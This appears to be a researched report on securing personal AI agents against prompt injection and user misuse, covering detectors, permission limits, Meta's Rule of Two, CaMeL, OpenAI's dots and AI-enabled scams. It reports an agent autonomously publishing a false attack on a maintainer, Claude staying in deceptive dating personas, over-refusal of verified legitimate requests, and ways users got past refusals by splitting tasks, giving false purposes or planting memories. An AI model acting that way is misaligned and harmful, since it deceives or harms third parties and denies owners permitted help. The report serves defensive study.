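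The argument is weaker against detectors that don't have to judge whether a text is true. An action check could have stopped the restructuring email's attack, because research into a company process doesn't require sending an employee's address to an outside site. Filters also remain useful against crude attacks, which make up most of those found in surveys of the public web. OpenAI itself uses automated monitors alongside its other protections.

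Using several layers of detection helps because an attack must get past all of them. If a content filter misses 20% of attacks and an action check misses 10%, only 2% would get past both, provided that their errors are independent. Their errors often won't be independent, because a believable story can mislead two models that read the same text. Keeping that text away from the action check, as Google and Anthropic do, makes shared errors less likely, but both layers can still miss an attack when the harmful action looks plausible.

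The effect of layering detectors on false alarms depends on how they are arranged. If either of two detectors can block an item and each wrongly flags 1%, together they may block almost 2% of harmless items. If the second examines only what the first has flagged, false alarms fall. In the example with a million items, a second check with the same error rates would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and keep about 90 of the 95 true ones, again assuming independent errors. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, but about five more attacks would be missed. Anthropic's second stage similarly reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

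Tests of complete systems suggest that layers of defense help, but how much depends on the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 in browser tests was 3.7% without auto mode's two layers and zero with them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an automatic action review in OpenAI's Codex reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only about 0.09% had succeeded without it, so that result is weak evidence of how much the extra layers helped.

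The Frontier Model Forum recommends using classifiers to check incoming text, model activity and outputs, along with fixed limits on tools and actions that no text in the agent's context can override. Because methods for dealing with prompt injection are still immature, it advises that security "should not rely on detection alone".

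## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Once an attack gets past the detectors, the harm depends on what the agent can do. Many designers expect some attacks to succeed and plan for this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and offers design advice to use until models can reliably detect and refuse it. OpenAI also expects some manipulation to succeed, and recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, then building those.

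If an email agent reads strangers' email but can't send anything, a hostile email can distort its summary but do little else. If an agent can send the owner's files but reads only what the owner writes, strangers can't influence it. If an agent both reads strangers' email and can send the owner's files, one email from a stranger could make it send out the owner's tax return. Only this third agent has both a source (strangers' email) and a sink (the ability to send files). Each design below weakens the connection between source and sink, but also interferes with some ordinary errands.

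### Narrow permissions

The simplest limit is to withhold abilities the agent doesn't need. For example, an agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't send mail. If software outside the model enforces the limit, nothing in an email can remove it.

Neither logins nor permissions control what an agent does with its access. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. OpenAI recommends limiting access to what the agent needs in its instructions for workplace agents. By default, these agents ask before they change anything in a connected app.

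*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) measured how much finer limits reduce an agent's usefulness and speed. Its system, CSAgent, checks an agent's actions against access policies, and in the tests it ended a task as soon as an action broke one. Usefulness fell by 9.33% on average across three benchmarks. The loss was below 5% on two of them, so if the average weights the benchmarks equally, it was about 18% or more on the third, AgentDojo. The researchers attribute the larger loss mainly to tasks that depend on information from untrusted sources. CSAgent also added 48% to AgentDojo's running time, compared with less than 5% on the other two. AgentDojo is probably the best guide of the three for an agent that handles mail, because such an agent regularly works with text written by other people.

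### Isolated workspaces and spending caps

An isolated workspace is a separate computer or virtual machine where the agent does its work. A harmful program running there can't read the files on the owner's laptop, provided that the isolation holds and the owner hasn't connected the two. The ChatGPT Atlas agent instead acts inside the owner's browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent works there with "the same space, context, and data", and that its usefulness also makes it a more valuable target.

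Isolation doesn't protect accounts that the owner connects to the workspace. Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had its own virtual machine, but one of them, Jarvis, could still send out private emails because it had access to the mailbox. Meta describes a stricter setup in which a research assistant's browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information. The assistant could compare hotels for its owner but couldn't book one through the owner's account.

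A spending cap can put an exact limit on how much money a manipulated agent loses. If an agent can spend up to $50 per purchase without asking, a hijacked agent could make ten purchases in an evening and lose $500, so the owner also needs a limit on the total. With a total limit of $200 a month, the agent can't lose more than that in a month, however clever the attack, as long as the payment system enforces the limit. The cap won't usually stop a seller from steering the agent to the wrong headphones, because the price will usually be below the limit. It also doesn't protect the owner's privacy, and the owner will have to approve larger payments, such as a flight or a rental deposit, separately.

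### Safe Url

EchoLeak sent out private data inside a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how Safe Url is meant to prevent this.

Safe Url looks up the exact address an agent is about to open in an index of public web pages. A crawler builds this index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts, so an address in it is much less likely to contain an owner's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent either tries another site or shows the owner a warning and lets the owner decide. A list of trusted websites would not be enough, because many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere.

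The guarantee is only that the agent should not quietly leak the user's data in the web address of something it fetches. OpenAI says that this doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or rule out harmful instructions on the page. Checking an address also doesn't protect data that the agent sends in an email.

The index is also bound to lack some legitimate addresses, such as a private link to a booking. OpenAI doesn't say how often owners see the warning, but it acknowledges that the frequent false alarms caused by strict site lists "can train people to click through prompts without thinking".

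### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule, published in October 2025, applies the idea of source and sink to a whole session. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a job needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary agent that reads an inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker, which requires all three properties.

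| Property removed | How Email-Bot would work | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from shops, new clients and strangers |
| B | Works without private data, for example in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| C | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new people |

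The rule is easy to apply, and Meta says that following it reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", meaning the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. This is true only if the labels are right. Even a message from a close friend can be hostile, because the friend's account may have been hacked or the friend may have forwarded the message without noticing.

An agent can also switch between pairs of properties during a session. Meta's example starts with web access and no private data (A and C), then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate. The order matters because an agent that could still communicate after the switch would have all three properties while hostile text remained in its context. A new session starts with a fresh context, but a stored memory that came from a stranger's email is still untrusted input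 when the harness loads it.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of an attack, such as false information in an answer. Meta also gives no measurements of how much less useful the rule makes an agent. The rule is difficult to apply in practice because the errands people want from a personal agent usually need all three properties. Moving the dinner with Priya, for example, involves a restaurant's web page, a private calendar and an outgoing message. Under the rule, such an agent needs supervision, which in most products means asking the owner. Meta expects background work to be hard to fit into the rule because asking a person may be "disruptive or ineffective". It is researching agents that could do the supervising.

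### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets one agent use private data and untrusted content but controls how each can affect the other. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model sees the owner's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

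Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Priya the menu that a restaurant has emailed. The privileged model, which never reads the email, writes a plan to look up Priya's address in the contacts, find the email, extract the menu and send it. The quarantined model then reads the email and returns the menu. An instruction in the email to send a tax return to a stranger has no effect, because the plan has no such step. If the attacker tries to replace Priya's address, the interpreter can trace the new address to the email and block the message.

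In AgentDojo, this stopped nearly all prompt injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure there than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small loss of usefulness. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that its policies can block some unsafe actions even if an attacker has corrupted the model's plan.

CaMeL can't check whether the menu is accurate. The quarantined model may also return a misleading summary that the owner acts on. *CaMeLoT* criticizes the policies as "temporally local", a limitation that makes it hard to write rules about a whole sequence of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which built a similar agent on a formally verified interpreter, found further gaps in CaMeL's protection.

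The strict separation also makes some errands difficult. If the restaurant's page asks guests to confirm a change by replying with the party size, the right next step depends on untrusted text that the planning model hasn't seen. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports this kind of problem in tests of its agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent needed softer defences for certain classes of task, though its design makes each exception explicit.

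Several studies have measured the drawbacks of this approach. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) counted the tokens CaMeL used with GPT-4o. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) tested GAAP, a related system that completed at least as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL did. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

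| Design | Test | Published cost, compared with an unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median task |
| GAAP | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 1.3 times the input tokens and 9.6 times the output tokens |
| CaMeL's separation for computer use | OSWorld | At best, 57% of a frontier model's performance |

GAAP writes so much because its plans cover many possible situations, only one of which occurs. Other designs that track information flow need extra turns. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two such systems make separate calls to a quarantined model, and one also spends turns on planning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code.

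*Indirect Prompt Injections* found that a simpler defence, which cleans the text before the agent reads it, was at least as secure as CaMeL and used about half the input tokens of an unprotected agent. But that result depends on the attacks in the benchmark, and a persuasive new attack might get through the cleaning. The main reason to use CaMeL anyway is that its protection depends less on recognizing an attack.

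Computer use is harder to secure because an agent normally looks at the screen before each step. The secure version has to write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen may show. At best it kept 57% of the performance of frontier models, although it improved some smaller open models by up to 19%. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but may be able to alter what the agent sees so that it takes the wrong branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website. The researchers call this branch steering and conclude that preventing it requires additional defences.

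### The safeguards OpenAI announced for dots

OpenAI combined several of these ideas in dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026), published on launch day, 29 September, describes a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. The details that follow are OpenAI's own account, even where they come from press reports.

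**The workspace** is a cloud computer that the owner can open to see what the dot is doing. With permission, a dot can also work on its owner's laptop, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), but this gives up part of the benefit of isolation. When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it has read-only access to the owner's apps. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) adds that the dot can't control a browser during this work either. Hostile text could still influence what the dot later proposes, but separate checks apply to follow-up actions.

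**Secure sign-ins** keep passwords away from the model. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to supported websites with saved logins once the owner approves. If the login is stored in 1Password, the model never sees the password, according to OpenAI's help pages as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), so an attacker can't get the dot to reveal it. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, and a hijacked dot could misuse the account during that time without the password. Passwords that owners paste into the chat aren't protected either.

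**Custom rules** let owners define what a dot can do on its own. How much protection they offer depends on whether software enforces them or the model only reads them. This difference mattered a great deal in Motwani's test of memory labels.

A separate check called auto-review examines actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information. Another system monitors the dot and can pause or stop it. Owners must approve purchases, and they must handle password changes and money transfers themselves.

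OpenAI says that its defences against malicious instructions "do not eliminate" the risk. One gap is that owners currently can't view, delete or directly modify a dot's individual memories, according to OpenAI, as quoted by Xcelcor. An owner who suspects that someone has planted a false fact therefore can't look for it or remove it.

There is little evidence from outside OpenAI on how well these safeguards work. Riley and TechSpot report the safeguards without testing them, and Xcelcor compared the settings with OpenAI's help pages but didn't try them on an account. The Codex test that Anthropic commissioned found that an automatic action review helped, but it doesn't show how well auto-review protects someone's mail.

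TechSpot reports that the AI agent Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over. The report doesn't mention an attack, so this may have been the agent's own mistake. A limit on sending private information would help against both attacks and mistakes.

### Asking the owner

Most of these designs leave some decisions to the owner, which works only if owners notice when something is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do.

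The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them well educated and frequent users of AI. Each person completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent the researchers had manipulated. In one, a travel agent inflated a price to favour a certain vendor. In another, an email agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. The participants didn't know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

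Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Of those shown a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something was wrong, compared with 20% of those shown a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those interrupted by an alert when the agent produced something suspicious. Most people therefore missed the attack even when it triggered an alert. Fewer still could say what had happened, at 2.7% with the notice and apparently 17.2% with the alert.

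The alert helped least with the tasks closest to a personal agent's work:

| Task | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort that checking takes. A person can see at a glance that a cover letter is odd, but has to look up a fare elsewhere to check it.

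These percentages are less precise than they look. The text reports groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables report 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% matches the tables, but those group sizes don't fit the balanced random assignment the text describes. If the alert group had 60 people, each task's alert figure would come from about 20 people, and the difference between 20% and 25% overall could easily be chance. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent.

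Before the tasks, about 76% of participants said they often checked an AI system's work, and those who were confident they could spot problems did no better than the rest. Only 24% saw the notice at the start. People who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often came away trusting the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product.

The study is only indirect evidence about approval prompts, because the participants weren't asked to approve one specific action. In Anthropic's more direct test in Claude Code, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

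Frequent approval prompts make careful reading less likely, because each harmless request gives the owner another reason to read the next one less carefully. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in a year is the result of an attack, an owner who approves everything will be right 7,299 times out of 7,300. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on this "warning fatigue", and one of their participants, a teacher, had stopped thinking that AI needed double or triple checking because "this was just fine". The study's sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so they can't show what months of prompts would do.

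Approval prompts are more useful if they are rare and easy to check. A payment request could show the full amount, the recipient and where the account number came from, so the owner could spot a number taken from a stranger's email. Li and colleagues similarly recommend interrupting people only in ways that make the problem easy to verify. OpenAI's rule that owners must transfer money themselves goes further, because it removes the approval button that an owner might press without thinking. But an owner who copies the account number from the agent's summary of a forged email will still pay the wrong person.

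## Users who turn an agent on other people

*Misuse* is a user's deliberate use of an agent to harm or deceive someone else. Approval prompts protect an owner from outsiders, but they don't prevent misuse, because the user will approve every step. Filters have no hidden text to find, because the instructions come from the user. The victim often doesn't know that an agent is involved.

### What an agent adds to old kinds of harm

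Harassment, fraud and stalking used to take a lot of time, which limited how many people one person could target and for how long. An agent does much of the work itself. Someone who checks a former partner's posts every morning may eventually tire of it, but an agent scheduled to check them continues until somebody turns it off. An agent can also hold many conversations at once and remember what each person said.

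Access to accounts and search makes other harms easier. If a couple separate and forget to stop sharing a calendar, one partner's agent can read where the other will be on Thursday. An agent that can read years of someone's messages has enough samples to imitate that person's writing. An agent can also search public pages for a person's employer, home town and relative's name, and combine them into one profile.

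Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

### What the AI did and what people did

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI described several scams in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and another in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). Most of these users worked with ordinary chatbots or built their own software rather than using a consumer agent such as Muse, but they relied on abilities that personal agents also have.

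| Operation | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 fake dating apps (Anthropic) | Helped build the apps and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, posing as invented people | Told the AI never to admit that it was automated, and made live video calls so that the profiles seemed real |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist (Anthropic) | Copied the activist's style and talked with the activist's contacts | Chose the target, set the political aims and reviewed content in a committee |
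| Fake dating agency for Indonesian men (OpenAI) | Posed as a receptionist, then wrote and translated messages | Bought advertisements, took over conversations and collected payments |
| Fake law firms for people who had already been defrauded (OpenAI) | Translated messages, wrote in the style of a lawyer and made false membership cards | Ran the scam and demanded fees in advance |
| Investment, romance and police impersonation scams from Cambodia (OpenAI) | Translated messages and made fake profiles and forged documents | Talked to the targets and told them where to send money |

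The dating apps came closest to running without people. A studio in China used Claude for more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026, with an average of up to 94 messages per person. The apps advertised that everyone on them was human. The feed had about three AI personas for each real person, and the real people were paid workers who did what Claude could not, such as appearing on video. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap.

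The activist's case comes closest to someone turning a personal agent on other people. Its users shared an AI agent with long-term memory and told it in Persian that it was now the activist. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn their style, then held live political conversations with contacts who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking to an AI. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic linked the operation to an exiled Iranian opposition group but could not verify how much control the group's leaders had over it.

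Other users mainly wanted information about their targets. One Chinese state security bureau used Claude to profile activists abroad and asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Having these details in one place makes it easier to follow or intimidate marchers, even if they are all public.

OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October 2026 and covers Russian and Iranian operations that used invented journalists and a sham think tank to spread political messages.

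It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the harm. OpenAI's figures for the dating agency come mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. It also found that AI-written content did not appear to decide whether an operation succeeded. For the dating agency, targeted advertising seemed to matter more.

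The selection of cases is also skewed, because Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel" activity, which it says is not typical. Someone who uses an agent to monitor a former partner would probably not appear in such a report, even if this is common. The scammers may also be victims. Some of the Cambodian users kept records of workers' debts and fines or discussed escape attempts, which is consistent with other reporting that criminal groups force people to run scams.

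### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it. The account belonged to an agent that appeared to run on OpenClaw, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

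Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent more time describing it than making the change would have taken. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a roughly 1,100-word attack on him that included false claims. It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

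Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimated that about a quarter of the comments on the dispute sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. This is an impression from reading comments, not a survey. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that an AI had fabricated them.

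The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said the aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's data but not other people's. It scheduled its own tasks and had instructions to blog often about its work.

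The operator said they supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent then ran for another six days.

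The agent's personality file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each session, partly explains its behavior. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be cruel or leak private information. Nothing in the file resembled a jailbreak. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

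In a later post, Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack on its own | 75% | It worked for 59 hours without a break, wrote faster than a person could and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout and released no full activity log |
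| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have made such an attack before |

These odds are Shambaugh's own estimate, and he was the target. If the most likely explanation is right, this was a case of negligence, because nobody set out to hurt him. Shambaugh argues that intent matters little to victims, since anyone could now get an agent to do the same thing on purpose. But intent does matter for prevention, because requiring approval before publication would probably have stopped an accident, while an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

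### How users get harmful help

Some users are open about what they are doing. One of the Cambodian scammers gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Open requests are the easiest to refuse, but a refusal doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. The same person later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

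Other users give a false purpose. The instructions behind the dating personas read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in a single exchange revealed that the apps were deceiving people for money. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued as the persona, including when someone had disclosed a serious illness.

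Users can also rephrase a request that the model has refused. In Malaysia, Claude identified a document as political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a surveillance report, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

Spreading a task over many conversations hides its purpose because each part looks harmless. An Iranian user developing spying tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces across later sessions. In another case, a Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane".

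#### A misleading personal history

An agent with memory can also use what it has stored about the user to judge a request. Someone could mention an invented job or hobby in ordinary conversation, then ask for something harmful that seems to fit it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested how much this helps by giving six models harmful requests from a set of 750 test cases, with and without stored memories that made the requests look innocent. The memories came from four systems: A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and OpenClaw. Another model, Llama Guard, judged whether each answer gave help that should have been refused.

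According to the paper's discussion, the models gave harmful help in an average of 3.9% of cases without memory and 18.2% to 24.6% with it, depending on the system. Averaging the paper's results for individual models gives slightly different figures, 3.1% without memory and 19% to 23% with it, but the increase is large either way.

| Model | Harmful help without memory | With OpenClaw's memory | Range across all four memory systems |
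|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 14.0% | 11.2–14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.5–22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0% | 11.5% | 8.3–11.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 16.8% | 16.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 20.1% | 18.0–22.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.0% | 35.0% | 33.6–42.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers without memory, but about one in five of its answers were harmful when memory was added. Gemini 3 Pro started slightly worse but was the most resistant of the six models with memory. A provider that tests refusals only in fresh conversations would miss harmful answers that depend on memory.

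For OpenClaw, the researchers wrote the memories directly into its files, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have saved them from a conversation. A user who runs OpenClaw can edit those files too, so this method is fairly realistic.

The user doesn't always have to lie. In a separate test, agents given truthful memories were about twice as likely to agree inappropriately with a user's stored beliefs as they were without memory. An agent that remembers months of complaints about a neighbour might therefore be quicker to accept that the neighbour deserves a hostile letter, though this is an inference.

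Zhang and colleagues also built a defence called MemGate, a small program that checks whether each retrieved memory suits the current request before the model sees it. With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, it cut the rate of harmful help from 16.8% to 4.4%, close to the 2.5% rate without memory. The agent's score on a test of useful recall rose from 38.9 to 40.8. MemGate can protect other people when a provider runs it, but a user who runs the whole agent can leave it out.

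### How much the refusal results show

The tests scored only the models' answers. A model failed if it explained how to do something harmful, but the results don't show whether an agent would go on to send the messages or publish the post. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and current ones may refuse more often.

Records of actual misuse cover newer models but don't provide a refusal rate. Among the cases Anthropic reported, it found only one that involved misuse of its Claude Fable and Mythos models. That was a case of illicit distillation, in which another company copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. Better safeguards may explain this, but the report covers selected cases and can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

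Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian user but almost never broke character in the dating apps, where the requests were disguised. The samples are very different and Anthropic doesn't name the exact models, so the two results can't be compared precisely. But they suggest that whether Claude refuses can depend more on the user's honesty about the purpose than on how harmful the purpose is.

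### How misuse comes to light

#### Checks on single requests

A provider can use classifiers to check each request and answer, or rely on the model to refuse. Both methods are fast enough to prevent harm, and they work best when the request reveals its purpose. They miss deception that is visible only from outside the conversation, as with the dating apps. They are also less effective when users ask for help with tools that have many uses. For example, when two Iranian security units asked Claude for help with surveillance software, it refused their explicit requests for profiles and propaganda but helped with many of their programming requests.

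#### Patterns across conversations and accounts

Reviewing many conversations together can expose a task that a user has split up. Investigators look for repeated templates, the same targets, or accounts that share network addresses and software. Anthropic linked 29 accounts to one person in Bangladesh, who rotated among them to produce fake news. It also linked 16 accounts to the two Iranian units.

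In a separate analysis of misuse for hacking, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation, so the count excludes any accounts that went undetected.

Investigators cannot assume that each account belongs to one person. One person in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, while a single account that resold access to Claude served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Shared infrastructure can also mislead investigators, because many unconnected people use the same commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. The method works only if the provider has kept enough of the earlier conversations to compare.

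Even a correct match may have little lasting effect. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers covert access to its models, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

A user can also divide the work among models from several companies. Shambaugh's attacker did this, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) had already noted that the people OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to use several models. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban led Anthropic to a network producing fake political posts in Kenya.

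#### Reports from victims and other services

Victims of misuse don't see the conversation that produced it. Someone who receives a threatening WhatsApp message can report it to WhatsApp but may not know which AI company's model wrote it, if any. The companies then have to share the report with each other. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, and one of the influence operations in its February report after a lead from Meta.

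Public warnings can reach people whom a provider can't identify. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued alerts about the fake lawyers, who targeted people desperate to recover lost money. But victims usually report harm after it has happened, and some never learn enough to report it. The activist's contacts thought they were talking to a friend, and people who are secretly profiled see no sign of it. The dating apps tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

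Reports can also fail because nobody acts on them. In an unverified account under one of Shambaugh's posts, an anonymous commenter described deleting a social media page after a stalker used about 300 bots to send insults that included personal information. The commenter wrote that the police were not equipped to help and that website operators did not care. The account illustrates how much work targets face when they have to report each bot separately.

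#### Websites that identify visiting agents

A website may recognize an agent by its description of itself, its network address or behaviour that is unusual for a person. It can then block the visit, limit what the agent may do or ask for a human. Some agents are easy to spot. Crabby-rathbun's profile contained crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which OpenClaw users like, and its own site included a statement that it was not a person. Khodayari and Acharya found in their survey of the web that some website owners hide instructions in their pages to make bots reveal themselves.

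This method can protect a site even if the AI company has noticed nothing. It misses agents that hide what they are, and an agent that works inside its user's browser may look much like the user. People are also sometimes mistaken for agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as agents.

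Detecting an agent also doesn't reveal who is running it or what that person wants. Matplotlib's maintainers knew within minutes of looking that they were dealing with an agent, but they still don't know who ran it. A site that blocks every agent also turns away those that book restaurant tables or read pages aloud for their owners.

Blocking AI agents can also have side effects. Shambaugh's blog blocks them, and Shambaugh suspects that Ars Technica published invented quotations because a chatbot couldn't open the page and made up plausible ones. In the statement Shambaugh describes, Ars Technica confirmed that the quotations were fabricated but did not confirm this explanation.

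### Agents outside a provider's view

A provider's checks work only if the provider receives the requests. An agent such as OpenClaw can run on a user's own computer with a downloadable model, so that the prompts, memory and answers never leave the machine and there is no account to ban. The user can also turn off any filter that came with the software, or replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't.

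Downloadable models refuse many requests by default. In tests by Zhang and colleagues without memory, Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful help in 9% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 5%. Their makers trained them to refuse, but once somebody has downloaded a model, its maker can't check whether that training is intact or update that copy after an incident.

A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and write a profile of the person behind any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's use in building the platform. But the finished platform runs on the intelligence service's own computers with local models, so the ban did not affect it. The Chinese influence campaigns described in OpenAI's February report also used models that their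 operators ran themselves.

Even when no model provider can see an agent, its messages to victims pass through an email service or a social network, and the money goes through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. These companies can look for a hundred similar messages or a series of payments to one new account, whichever model wrote the text. They can't detect a user who only collects information, because searching public pages leaves few traces that differ from ordinary browsing.

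### Refusing people who need help

Someone whose former partner is sending threats might ask an agent to gather every message from that person, put them in order, list the accounts used and note each time the person turned up nearby. A lawyer or court may need this record. A stalker could ask for almost the same record of a former partner, and could also claim to be the victim.

In fraud, too, scammers and their targets can make much the same request. The people behind the fake law firms used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. A target who is unsure about a message might paste the same text into an assistant and ask for a translation. A filter that blocks the text because it belongs to a scam would leave the target without help when a warning could save the most money.

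Neither company says in its threat reports how many people its safeguards wrongly refused. The closest measurement comes from the fraud tests by He and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5 refused 32% of legitimate requests even after checks had confirmed them. Those requests weren't about abuse, so the rate for abuse victims could be higher or lower. Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

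Anthropic discusses the same problem in biology, where one piece of knowledge may help make either a vaccine or a weapon. It concludes that when a user's intent can't be identified reliably, a classifier can't both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. It therefore favours limiting access to its most capable biology tools to users it has verified.

That solution works better for laboratories, which can prove what they are, than for people in danger. Someone who has just left a violent partner may have no document to show and good reason not to give a company more personal details. Lawyers and shelters could enrol on their clients' behalf, but many victims look for help before contacting either.

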